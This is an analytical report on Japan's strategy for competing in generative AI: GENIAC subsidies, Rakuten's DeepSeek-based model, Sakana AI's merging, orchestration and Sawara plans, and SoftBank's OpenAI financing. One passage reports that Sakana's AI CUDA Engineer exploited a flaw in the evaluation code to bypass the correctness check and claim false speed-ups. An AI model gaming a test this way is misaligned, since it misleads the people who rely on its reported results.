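# Japan's strategy for competing in generative AI against the United States and China

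## Japan's starting position and the GENIAC compute subsidies

Japan is trying to build a generative AI industry with far less money and computing power (known as compute) than American and Chinese companies have. The competition centers on foundation models, large AI models that learn from broad data and that developers then adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to steering a robot arm. Most of the expense usually comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, image or sound across an enormous body of examples. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations this requires as about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about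 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a thousand of Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, or GPUs, roughly five weeks.

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres within four years. A month later, China's Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years. Akimoto (2025), a METI official, writes in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* that the Japanese government plans more than 10 trillion yen of public support by fiscal 2030, or about $67 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. That sum covers semiconductor factories as well as AI, and about 4 trillion yen of it is financing such as equity stakes and loan guarantees.

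Japan's models also trail. The e-commerce group Rakuten (2026) describes its Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a government grant, as the country's largest high-performance model. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rakuten-junliu measured a score of 85.3% (*RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, Hugging Face). OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. The three-year lag is a rough measure because test settings differ, and it probably understates the gap because the best models now score near the maximum.

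### How GENIAC works

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) launched the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) to address the shortage of compute. In *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2 February 2024), METI argued that Japan's own capacity to develop generative AI might determine whether the country could count on having the technology at all. There was also a trade argument. Japan's deficit in digital services was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and Akimoto warns that it could reach about 10 trillion by 2030, more than the country spends on imported crude oil. NEDO, the public research-funding agency that works with METI, pays the grants from an older programme for post-5G communications.

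Applicants arrange their own computing capacity by negotiating with a cloud provider, then list the chip type, rental period and price in their application. METI's *計算リソースについて*, the compute rules for cycle 4, allows them to include an expected exchange rate in that price, which is sensible when the bill follows the dollar. National universities and public research institutes cannot be the supplier. Every project must develop a foundation model. It may also include developing the software around a model and running a trial with outside users, provided the trial is free during the grant period.

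Reviewers look for a firm plan to obtain the compute, and they give credit for an outside trial because it makes the route to practical use clearer. METI's *計算リソースについて*, which governed cycle 3, told applicants without such a trial that reviewers would put more weight on novelty and target performance.

The state then pays part of the computing costs for about six months. Large companies in the first three cycles received half of their eligible costs. Start-ups and smaller firms received a fixed sum in cycle 1 and two-thirds of eligible costs afterwards. Cycle 1 covered only fees to two American providers, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but from cycle 2 developers could choose any provider. Recipients may rent machines before or after the six months at their own expense.

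In return, recipients join study sessions, seminars and meetings with possible customers and investors. Eighteen of them presented their work to about 120 guests on 27 May 2025 (METI, 2026). How much recipients publish varies by project. Rakuten released its model for anyone to download. At the cycle 3 kickoff, Degas, which builds models for satellite images, promised to make part of its results public (METI, 2025).

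METI's overviews give this support as a share of each developer's costs and don't state a budget for each cycle. The first three cycles supported 53 projects in total, 20 of which appear in METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* for cycle 2. METI announced cycle 4 on 4 June 2026 in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

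| Cycle | Development period | Projects | What the state pays | Typical project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | 33 in cycles 1 and 3 together | Fixed sum for smaller firms, half for large firms | Japanese language model with 100 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 20 | Two-thirds for smaller firms, half for large firms | Model that interprets road scenes for self-driving cars |
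| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | See cycle 1 | As in cycle 2 | Real-time speech model for simultaneous interpreting |
| 4 | Late July 2026–late January 2027 (planned) | 16 | Compute fees for about six months | Model that predicts bleeding seconds ahead during surgery |

### Paying for the machines themselves

GENIAC helps developers rent computing power, while a separate scheme under the Economic Security Promotion Act subsidizes companies that build computing infrastructure. In 2024, METI approved up to 72.5 billion yen under this scheme for five GPU-cloud projects. The OECD policy database entry *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) lists up to 50.1 billion yen for Sakura Internet, 10.2 billion for the telecoms company KDDI, 7.7 billion for Highreso and Highreso Kagawa, and less than 3 billion each for GMO Internet and a joint bid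 by RUTILEA and AI Fukushima. The ministry was worried about dependence on foreign providers, as Japanese companies hold only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services.

By March 2025 the scheme had added about 9.8 exaflops, or 9.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Akimoto expects 60 exaflops by the end of fiscal 2027. If training used 40% of the chips' peak speed, as is common, the rule of thumb above implies that 9.8 exaflops could train the 100-billion-parameter example in three and a half days. Japan had enough hardware for one respectable run. But a run a hundred times larger, which is nearer to what the leading American laboratories attempt, would take almost a year and leave no capacity for other customers. At 60 exaflops it would take about two months.

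The two subsidies can support the same project. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up selected for cycle 4, is using Sakura Internet's cloud for its project, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. The state has thus supported both the cloud provider and its customer, and more of the money spent on renting compute stays in Japan than in cycle 1, although the chips still come from Nvidia.

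Developers can also apply to use ABCI, a public supercomputer owned by the national research institute AIST. GENIAC grants appear not to cover it, because the program bars public research bodies as suppliers. ABCI's *Advance Notice* offers a 15% discount to teams building general-purpose "frontier" models if they reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days between July 2026 and March 2027. With eight GPUs per node, the minimum booking is 256 GPUs, which is enough for a serious research project but well short of what a frontier training run needs.

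### From language models to factories and robots

METI described the purpose of cycle 1 as building up developers' basic fitness, and general language models suited that purpose. ABEJA and Preferred Networks, which both took part in several cycles, have since moved to more specialized projects. ABEJA spent its first two cycles on Japanese language models and the third on agents that plan and use tools. For cycle 4, it is building an assistant that draws on the knowledge of veteran mechanics to find the cause of a fault in a car and propose the repair. Preferred Networks took part in cycle 2 with a plan to build the world's largest high-quality dataset and train a language model on it. Its cycle 4 project uses laboratory measurements to correct an existing model of materials, so that it predicts properties such as melting points more accurately.

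METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026) lists sixteen cycle 4 projects. Only Sakana AI's is under "language", and it adapts existing open models at low cost. The other fifteen include two projects each in medicine, manufacturing and finance, a taxi company's self-driving model, and a search model that the flea-market app Mercari will train on records of more than 4 billion items.

Three weeks before that announcement, the ministry had widened the programme beyond compute. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026), dated 14 May, covered nine one-year projects on turning factory and company records into training data, together with two on foundation models that directly control vehicles, drones or ships. The robotics grants run for up to three years, compared with six months for an ordinary compute grant. Four days later, NEDO opened a further call for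 robot models, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領*.

METI reasons that developers have used up much of the public web and that the remaining data is held by firms. Japan has a lot of this data. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc, who normally compete in industrial robots, are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data from manual factory work. Another project is gathering 100 terabytes from the production equipment of about 100 companies. In separate policy slides, METI contrasts foreign work centred on language with Japanese models for production control, chemicals and elderly care, where it thinks Japan could take a large place in world markets.

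The argument is plausible, but Japan is not the only country with factories, and nobody has yet shown that raw machine logs can be prepared for use at scale. The logs come in incompatible formats and often make sense only to the people who run the machines, which is why METI is paying for nine projects on preparing them.

Some money now goes to users rather than model builders. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) announces a contest offering up to 630 million yen, nearly all of it for applications that relieve shortages of essential workers. The contest also offers compute worth up to 400 million yen to students who want to train a model.

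### What the funded models can do

Akimoto credits the programme with a model of 100 billion parameters, trained from scratch, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. The slide doesn't name the model or the test. In a December comparison of Japanese models by Rakuten (2025), Stockmark's 100-billion-parameter model scored 7.48 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, while GPT-4o scored 8.67 and PLaMo 2.1 Prime, from Preferred Networks, scored 7.85. Stockmark and Preferred Networks had both received GENIAC money. Rakuten is a competitor, and METI may have had another model or an exam-style test in mind, but these scores make the official claim hard to accept as a general statement about ability in Japanese.

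In the same table, a 32-billion-parameter model from ABEJA scored 8.04, beating a model three times its size that Japanese engineers had built from scratch. ABEJA had adapted its model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and modify), with additional Japanese training. A developer with six months of subsidised compute therefore has good reason to adapt an existing open-weight model rather than train one from scratch.

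Rakuten took the same approach with a much larger model. Its AI 3.0 has about 700 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. GENIAC paid part of the training cost, which Rakuten did not publish. The company reported a score of 8.88, 0.21 points ahead of GPT-4o. That lead is small for a test of 80 questions, and GPT-4o itself graded the answers. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. It dated from May 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 four months before Rakuten's announcement.

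### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the word "domestic"

Rakuten released the parameters of its Rakuten AI 3.0 model on 17 March 2026. Within a day, users had found the label "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, the name of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published in December 2024. The fullest account is *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), an openly hostile article from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media. It reports that the number and width of the layers match DeepSeek-V3 exactly, and that Rakuten at first left out DeepSeek's licence text but later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

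Much of this can be checked without the site. The official model card (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active per token, the same as DeepSeek-V3. The description of a compressed copy by rakuten-junliu includes the words "DeepSeek-V3 architecture". The December press release mentions three dense layers, eight experts per token and one shared expert, all of which match DeepSeek's published design.

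AI 3.0 is very probably a DeepSeek model with further training, as the reports say. The shared design alone doesn't prove this, since a company could copy the design and train new parameters from scratch. But Rakuten wrote of "leveraging the best models from the open source community", and the later copyright notice also suggests that it started from DeepSeek's parameters. The Taiwanese site goes too far in calling the model a mere renaming, since Rakuten says it trained the model extensively on its own Japanese and English data. Rakuten's December table doesn't include the original DeepSeek-V3, so it doesn't show how much that training added.

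DeepSeek's licence permits all of this so long as the copyright notice stays in place, but Rakuten failed to disclose its use of DeepSeek. Neither of its two press releases named DeepSeek, and the company had made no public comment when the Taiwanese site wrote. Rakuten had been more open about its earlier 7-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA hosts and whose description credits the French model Mistral-7B. The result also differed from the plan. At the kickoff of cycle 3 in July 2025, Rakuten's Yu Hirate promised a proprietary model with a new component called Factorization Memory, meant to avoid the high costs and long-text limits of the usual designs. Neither press release mentions this component.

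GENIAC's rules can allow such a model. For cycle 4, METI counts three things as foundation models: a model trained from scratch, an existing model from any country that has had further pre-training, and a fine-tuned version of a Japanese model. Fine-tuning is lighter training that adapts a finished model to follow instructions or do a particular kind of work. A DeepSeek model therefore qualifies if the applicant continues its pre-training, but not if the applicant only fine-tunes it. Rakuten has not said publicly which it did.

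"Domestic" can mean that Japanese engineers trained the base model, that they did the later training, or only that a Japanese company runs the model on its own machines. Rakuten AI 3.0 meets the last definition but not the first. Japan's privacy regulator had warned that DeepSeek's own service stores personal data in China, and Rakuten avoids that problem by running a downloaded copy in its isolated cloud. But Rakuten will still depend on DeepSeek or another developer for its next base model unless it learns to pre-train one of that size itself.

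### The case that the grants are too small

Six months is a short time to build a foundation model and find a use for it, and sixteen recipients with different aims cannot pool the compute they rent. A critic can fairly say that METI has spread compute thinly when it is more useful concentrated. Companies that met the developers in May 2025 had related complaints. Yutaka Terasawa of ITOCHU Techno-Solutions, a systems integrator, thought GENIAC's support "highly meaningful" but found few models that a customer could use immediately. Takuya Ban of Nomura Research Institute wanted standard benchmarks to compare the funded models with foreign ones. Koji Maruyama of SBI Investment said Japanese start-ups raise small funding rounds because corporate customers are slow to decide to buy. METI published these remarks on its own website alongside much praise, which makes them more credible than criticism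 from a rival.

Takuya Watanabe, who directs METI's AI strategy office, says the variety is deliberate. He says GENIAC exists to support "diverse foundation models" and to make Japan a country that develops AI as well as using it. Masafumi Kinoshita of ABEJA, a beneficiary of the programme, says it has increased the number of people in Japan who can build and apply language models. Watanabe's defence of variety is a good one for specialised models. A system that watches surgery needs operating-theatre video far more than it needs 10²⁶ operations, and a few hundred GPUs for half a year may well be enough to train it.

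The critics have the stronger case on general-purpose models, and the ministry's actions suggest that it partly agrees. In December 2025, NEDO invited bids for an outside study on how Japan should develop foundation models and get the most out of GENIAC's results (NEDO, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／生成ＡＩ基盤モデル開発のあり方及びＧＥＮＩＡＣの成果最大化に関する調査*, 2025). By July 2026, METI's plans included a national model for robots and other machines alongside the small grants. Noetra, the company that is to build the model, intends to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs (Hsiao, *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*, 2026).

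## Sakana AI: from combining existing models to training its own

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in July 2023. They believed that a Japanese start-up could never outspend the largest laboratories and should not try. Ha had led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo. Jones had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. According to Sakana AI's company profile, Ito worked at Japan's foreign ministry before he held executive posts at Mercari and Stability AI.

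Ha told the news agency AFP in September 2025 that everyone else was collecting the world's data and "building a gigantic model" (The Star, *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*, 2025). SpaceDaily quotes him as calling a newcomer's chance of success "quite low, especially in Japan", where it is hard to supply data centres with enough power. It was cheaper to get more out of models that other companies had already paid to train. *Sakana* means fish, and the founders think many models working together can be more capable than one huge model, much as fish following simple rules can move together as a school.

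Ha also argues more generally that intelligence arises from scarcity. At a company symposium in October 2026, he described an old experiment with a simulated walking robot (Sakana AI, 2026). When he required the software to minimise the robot's size and energy use, it designed a small machine that walked like an insect. Without those limits, it designed a brainless giant that fell over towards the goal. Limits can rule out tricks like this, but it does not follow that language models improve when their developers have fewer chips, and most of the field's progress since 2020 has come with more chips.

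When Sakana AI (2026) introduced a group for long-term research in September, it cited Jones's scientific doubts about whether scaling up the Transformer is enough, given that current systems still invent facts and cope badly with new situations.

### Breeding models instead of training them

The company's first well-known method, from March 2024, was evolutionary model merging. Merging means combining the parameters or layers of existing models into a new one. Hobbyists were already doing this by trial and error, with some success. Sakana AI (2024) replaced their intuition with an automatic search:

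1. Choose the parent models and a set of practice questions.
2. Generate a batch of recipes, each a list of numbers that fixes how to combine the parents.
3. Build the offspring and score them on the practice questions.
4. Keep the best recipes and use them to generate the next batch.
5. Repeat for 100 generations or more, then test the winner once on separate questions.

The computer runs the merged models and scores their answers, without training them in the usual sense. This takes far less computation than pre-training.

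A recipe can work in two ways. One is to mix parameters. If the parents all descend from the same base model, the change that each parent's training made to layer *l* is the difference between its parameters and the base's. The merged layer is then roughly

θ(l) = θ_base(l) + Σᵢ wᵢ(l) × [θᵢ(l) − θ_base(l)]

and the search looks for the weights wᵢ(l), which can differ from layer to layer. The full method also discards some of the changes, including those that pull in opposite directions.

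The other method leaves the parameters unchanged and changes the path data takes through the layers. A piece of text might pass through the first layers of one parent, jump to a middle layer of another and then return. With two parents of 32 layers each, Sakana AI let the search include or skip each layer in three successive passes, which allows 2¹⁹² routes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The search also adjusts the strength of the signal at each join, because a layer may receive input from a layer it was not trained with.

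The best-known product is EvoLLM-JP, a model for solving mathematical problems in Japanese. Sakana AI made it by combining Shisa Gamma, which was good at Japanese, with WizardMath and Abel, which were good at mathematics. The company tested all four models on the Japanese part of MGSM, a set of 250 school-level word problems.

| Model | Speciality or method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B | Japanese | 9.6% |
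| WizardMath 7B | Mathematics | 18.4% |
| Abel 7B | Mathematics | 30.0% |
| EvoLLM-JP 7B | Mixed parameters | 52.0% |
| EvoLLM-JP 10B | Mixed parameters, then rerouted data | 55.2% |

The merged model solved far more problems than its best parent, probably because it could both understand the question and do the arithmetic. Sakana AI's researchers had tried to merge such models by hand and failed. Rerouting added only eight correct answers out of 250, so most of the improvement came from mixing parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version also beat the previous best Japanese model of 70 billion parameters on average across nine general language tests, although the researchers had not selected it for those tests.

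These are 2024 results, and current models solve such problems easily, but the method has stayed relevant for longer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, and the technique was added to the open-source tools mergekit and Optuna Hub. But all three models merged to make EvoLLM-JP were derived from Mistral-7B. Merging can combine skills that already exist in related models, but somebody still has to pay to pre-train the model they derive from. It also can't be used on the strongest American models, because their owners do not release the parameters.

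### Fugu, a model that manages other models

To use closed models, Sakana AI combined their work instead of their parameters. In 2025 its researchers moved from what the company calls "mixing to create" to "mixing to use" with AB-MCTS, a search algorithm that lets several commercial models attempt a problem together. This work led to Fugu, a product released in June 2026. Customers send requests to Fugu as they would to any single model. Fugu is itself a language model, and Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes how it either answers directly or assembles a team from a pool of other companies' models.

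The method, a form of orchestration, comes from two research papers by the company's staff. In Trinity, a coordinator with only about 0.6 billion parameters picks a model at each turn and assigns it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The Conductor, with 7 billion parameters, writes instructions for each model in ordinary language and controls which models receive one another's answers. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the team's final answer was right. For a difficult programming request, such a system might have one model make a plan, another write the code from it, and a third check the code for errors, and then write up the result. It can also call a fresh copy of itself for part of the task.

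Sakana AI reports that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, stands "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on tests of engineering, science and reasoning. Neither was in Fugu's pool, so if the claim is right, a combination of weaker models matched stronger ones. The company also reports that Fugu beat three models publicly available at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on tasks from mechanical design to reading Japanese handwriting.

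The comparison has weaknesses. Sakana AI used scores reported by its rivals, which may have tested their models under different settings. A team of models also uses more computing power than one model answering once, so a fair test would let the single model use the same amount for repeated attempts and checking. Nearly 500 people tried Fugu before release. One engineer praised it for raising more than twenty issues in a code review where other tools raised about three, but this is an advantage only if most of those issues were real faults.

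Sakana AI's defence team came fifth in DIVER OSINT CTF 2026, an outside contest in investigating public information, and the company presented the result as a sign of what an agent built on Fugu could do. The ranking is only partial evidence of that, because it reflects the people on the team as well as the software. Sakana AI's own benchmark of Japanese financial exams, JFinBench, would have been a good test of Fugu, but the November results cover only twelve other models.

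One reason to want outside tests is that Sakana AI has published wrong results before. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote low-level code for Nvidia chips, and claimed that this code ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Users checked the results within a day, and one measured a threefold slowdown. A flaw in the company's evaluation code had let the system reuse memory and avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI admitted the error, apologised and promised to revise the paper. It later published a follow-up on building a sturdier benchmark, and its news page links to a press interview with Ha about the mistake and about AI systems that cheat. The company handled the correction openly, but its researchers had published an extraordinary speed-up without first ruling out a measurement error, the most ordinary explanation for such a result.

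### Can a team of foreign models make Japan independent?

One objection to Fugu is that it depends on the companies it competes with. If American laboratories raised their prices or withdrew access, Sakana AI would have little to coordinate. Sakana AI replies that every model in the pool is replaceable and Fugu can route requests around a supplier that drops out. It released Fugu soon after American export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's strongest models, and sells it partly as protection against similar interruptions.

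This protects well against the loss of one supplier, but much less well if Washington restricts several American companies at once, because the best remaining models would then be mostly Chinese. Customers can exclude particular models from the standard version of Fugu for legal or privacy reasons, and a Japanese ministry that also excluded the Chinese models would have few left to use. Sakana AI has also shown that it can rebuild the coordinator on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with similar results. The coordinator is therefore replaceable too, though an American company again did the pre-training.

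Sakana AI's second product line, Namazu, consists of open-weight models with additional Japanese training, which are harder to take away once a customer has downloaded them. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, names Meta and DeepSeek as the sources of the base models. The newest version, announced on 25 November 2026, is built on an Nvidia model. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a model of 30 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The developers continued pre-training the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and then did all the post-training, including fine-tuning. GENIAC supported the research behind the model.

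Sakana AI compared the result with Nvidia's own finished version of Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. It published all 25 scores, and the averages below are calculated from them.

| Type of test | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | Namazu Small (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (9 tests) | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Using documents and following instructions (8) | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
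| Knowledge (8) | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| All 25 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Namazu Small therefore leads a model four times its size by about four points. It scores higher on 13 of the 25 tests, and more than a third of the gap comes from a single web browsing test, where it scores 73.5 against 36.1. The larger model is ahead on seven of the eight knowledge tests. On short factual questions in Japanese, Namazu Small scores 8.0, slightly below Nvidia's Nano at 9.2 and far below Super at 24.9. Namazu Small is sold for its knowledge of Japan, so a higher score might have been expected, but Sakana AI acknowledges that its training did little to improve the model's knowledge.

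JFinBench suggests why. On those financial exams, Sakana AI found that most models failed mainly because they did not know Japanese rules, and seldom because of arithmetic. Among nine open-weight models, scores rose with the number of parameters (correlation 0.82). Small models have less room to store facts, but they can look them up. When the researchers gave all twelve models web access and a computer terminal, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one fell from 12.4 points to 4.4. Training a small model to search well and to stick to the documents it finds, as Sakana AI did with Namazu Small, is a sensible use of limited compute. A bank that runs its model offline will have to supply the documents itself.

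### Who pays for Sakana AI

The company has raised modest sums for its field. It announced a first round of $30 million. Nvidia joined a second round of about $200 million in September 2024, according to *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts the Series B round of November 2025 at 20 billion yen (about $135 million) and the valuation at about $2.6 billion. 凤凰网 gives $200 million for that round too, perhaps a mix-up with the previous round. 東洋経済オンライン's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026) gives a valuation of about 400 billion yen, which agrees with Sacra's. Using Sacra's figure for the Series B, the three rounds total roughly $365 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI and its partners plan to spend on American data centres.

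Sakana AI's main customers are large Japanese institutions. The bank MUFG signed a multi-year partnership with the company in 2025 and has since tested an AI lending assistant on real cases. Daiwa Securities is working with Sakana AI on a wealth management system, and the SMBC banking group is working with it on a system that drafts proposals for clients. MUFG owns shares in Sakana AI, as does SMBC's main bank, so their contracts are weaker evidence of demand than contracts with customers that have no stake in the company. Sakana AI did not release its first product for general sale, a research assistant called Marlin, until June 2026.

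Defence is the area growing fastest in importance for Sakana AI. The Ministry of Defence has commissioned work on intelligence analysis, and on 27 November 2026 the company set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, headed by Ito. In the announcement, Sakana AI argued that Japan needs to develop, own and operate more of its critical defence technology at home. The company evidently does not mean independence from the United States, since its shareholders include Google, Nvidia and In-Q-Tel, which invests for American intelligence agencies, and in November it appointed a former director of the US National Security Agency as an adviser. But a defence ministry can hardly send its secrets to a pool of foreign commercial models, and it may also want to know what went into the model it runs.

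### Sawara and the change of course

On 26 October 2026, at the same symposium where Ha praised scarcity, Sakana AI announced that it would pre-train its own series of models, provisionally named Sawara. Takuya Akiba, the company's chief scientist, said that a small model should follow in spring 2027 if work goes well. Ha plans a larger one later that year, according to 凤凰网, which cites an interview with CNBC. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) explains that starting from scratch will give the company control over the training data and methods, which it cannot have with a model from Nvidia or DeepSeek. Faisal reports that Ha told TechCrunch the long-term aim was manufacturing and physical AI, and that pre-training was the last thing Sakana AI needed to become "a full-stack company".

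Ha has long said that foundation models lose their value faster than almost any other asset in history. He used to give this as a reason not to train them, and in the CNBC interview he still described spending nothing on large models three years earlier as a strategic decision. He now says that progress in AI has made training from scratch practical by lowering the cost. Part of the saving is supposed to come from AI agents, which, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026), will help plan the pre-training experiments. Akiba gave further reasons in his symposium talk: data, training recipes and software have become easier to obtain, and a company can now train a model on its own tools and tasks until it beats a more general one.

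The arithmetic supports them for a small model. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano on about 25 trillion tokens, with about 3 billion of its parameters active for each token. The usual rule of thumb, applied to only the active parameters, gives 4.5 × 10²³ operations, or about two weeks on a thousand H100 chips. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final run would cost less than $1 million. Failed runs, experiments, data and salaries would bring the total to several times that, which Sakana AI could still afford. If Sawara Small is a model of this kind, AI agents that save researchers' time would matter more than cheaper chips, because the final run is a small part of the total cost.

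Whether Sawara abandons Sakana AI's founding strategy depends on how that strategy is defined. When it announced its Series B round, the company still contrasted its methods with "training yet another large foundation model from scratch", which it called reinventing the wheel. Less than a year later it had decided to pre-train a model itself, though it had already said at Fugu's release that it would add its own models to the pool. Ha now describes pre-training, post-training and orchestration as three pillars of Japan's AI sovereignty, and he wants Sawara to work alongside a separate model that predicts how the physical world behaves. The company has dropped its rule against pre-training but still prefers several cooperating models to one giant, so it is fairer to say that the small model extends the founding strategy than that it abandons it.

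The larger model is harder to reconcile with Ha's argument. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $175 million, more than the entire Series B round by Sacra's figure. If the model loses its value as quickly as Ha says, Sakana AI would have to find that money again within a year or two. Falling training costs would help, but they would also help its rivals and make existing models obsolete sooner. Sakana AI can avoid the problem by keeping the larger Sawara well below the frontier and specialising it for factories or defence, where customers will pay for control over the model even if an American one scores higher.

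## SoftBank: OpenAI and Stargate abroad, Noetra at home

SoftBank Group, Masayoshi Son's investment company, has paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. By comparison, Sakana AI might struggle to find $175 million for one large training run. SoftBank Group also controls the British chip designer Arm. Its separately listed Japanese telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., sells mobile contracts, runs data centres in Japan and is a core member of Noetra, the company that is to build the national robot model.

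Reports often confuse SoftBank Group with SoftBank Corp. 吳 (2026), in *日本政府聯手44企業發展實體AI 盼藉製造數據優勢突圍*, names SoftBank Group among Noetra's investors, but the launch announcement, NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), names SoftBank Corp. SoftBank Group provided the tens of billions that went to OpenAI in California.

### The stake in OpenAI

The Group first invested in OpenAI in September 2024 and committed to a much larger round in March 2025. It paid $7.5 billion that April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, TechInformed reports, while co-investors put in another $11 billion. This brought the Group's holding to about 11%.

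Two months later it agreed to invest $30 billion more. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three $10 billion payments, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. The Group made the last payment on schedule. Its total investment in OpenAI of $64.6 billion also includes about $4.6 billion of purchases outside the two big rounds.

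Amazon and Nvidia were the other main investors in the 2026 round. According to 中央社's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), the round attracted $122 billion in commitments and raised OpenAI's valuation to $852 billion. At that valuation, the Group's 13% stake is worth about $111 billion. But OpenAI is a private company, so the Group cannot sell its shares on an exchange. 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* cites press reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

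### Where the money came from

SoftBank Group sold its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and meant some of the proceeds for OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

Sales of that size could not cover the next $30 billion, so in March 2026 the Group took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term financing. According to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks offered up to $40 billion without collateral, due on 25 March 2027. The Group drew $30 billion. It later announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion early, on 15 September.

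SoftBank Group had meanwhile found other lenders. Around 20 banks lent it $11.9 billion for two years, Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reported. It also offered individual investors in Japan 1 trillion yen (about $6.5 billion) of seven-year bonds at 4.75%, its highest rate on ordinary bonds in 17 years. Later in September it sold $11.1 billion of dollar and euro bonds, which Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026) describes as a world record for "high-yield" bonds, which rating agencies consider riskier. The loan and bonds total about $29.5 billion.

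The foreign bonds funded the October payment to OpenAI, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a report on the Group's November accounts. The bridge loan no longer exists, but the Group appears to have replaced most of it with debt that falls due later.

Lenders were much less willing to accept the OpenAI shares themselves as security. The Group had sought to borrow $10 billion against them but cut the target to $6 billion because, 董 reports, lenders found it hard to value a private company. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that the Group had returned to the $10 billion figure and added a corporate guarantee, which would make the Group itself liable for the debt.

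### Is the bet too concentrated?

S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank Group in March 2026 because, according to The Next Web (2026), the Group's exposure to OpenAI was so large that it could weaken its access to cash and the quality of its other assets. A SoftBank Group bond notice from the following month shows an S&P rating of BB+, one step below investment grade. By the autumn the Group was promising bond investors its highest yields ever, and Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026) presents this as a sign of the pressure on Son to secure returns.

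Ordinary Japanese savers who hold the Group's retail bonds now share the risk. *We'll Pay 4.75% a Year* (Seo, 2026) points out that the Group's ability to repay these bonds depends on the value of OpenAI and Arm. Bondholders receive the same 4.75% however well OpenAI does, but they could lose money if it does very badly.

Son answers that OpenAI is "a clear leader" with unmatched technology and reach, and that the Group has "strong conviction in its continued growth". In March 2026 the Group valued its OpenAI holding at $79.6 billion, against a cost of $34.6 billion, for a paper profit of $45 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

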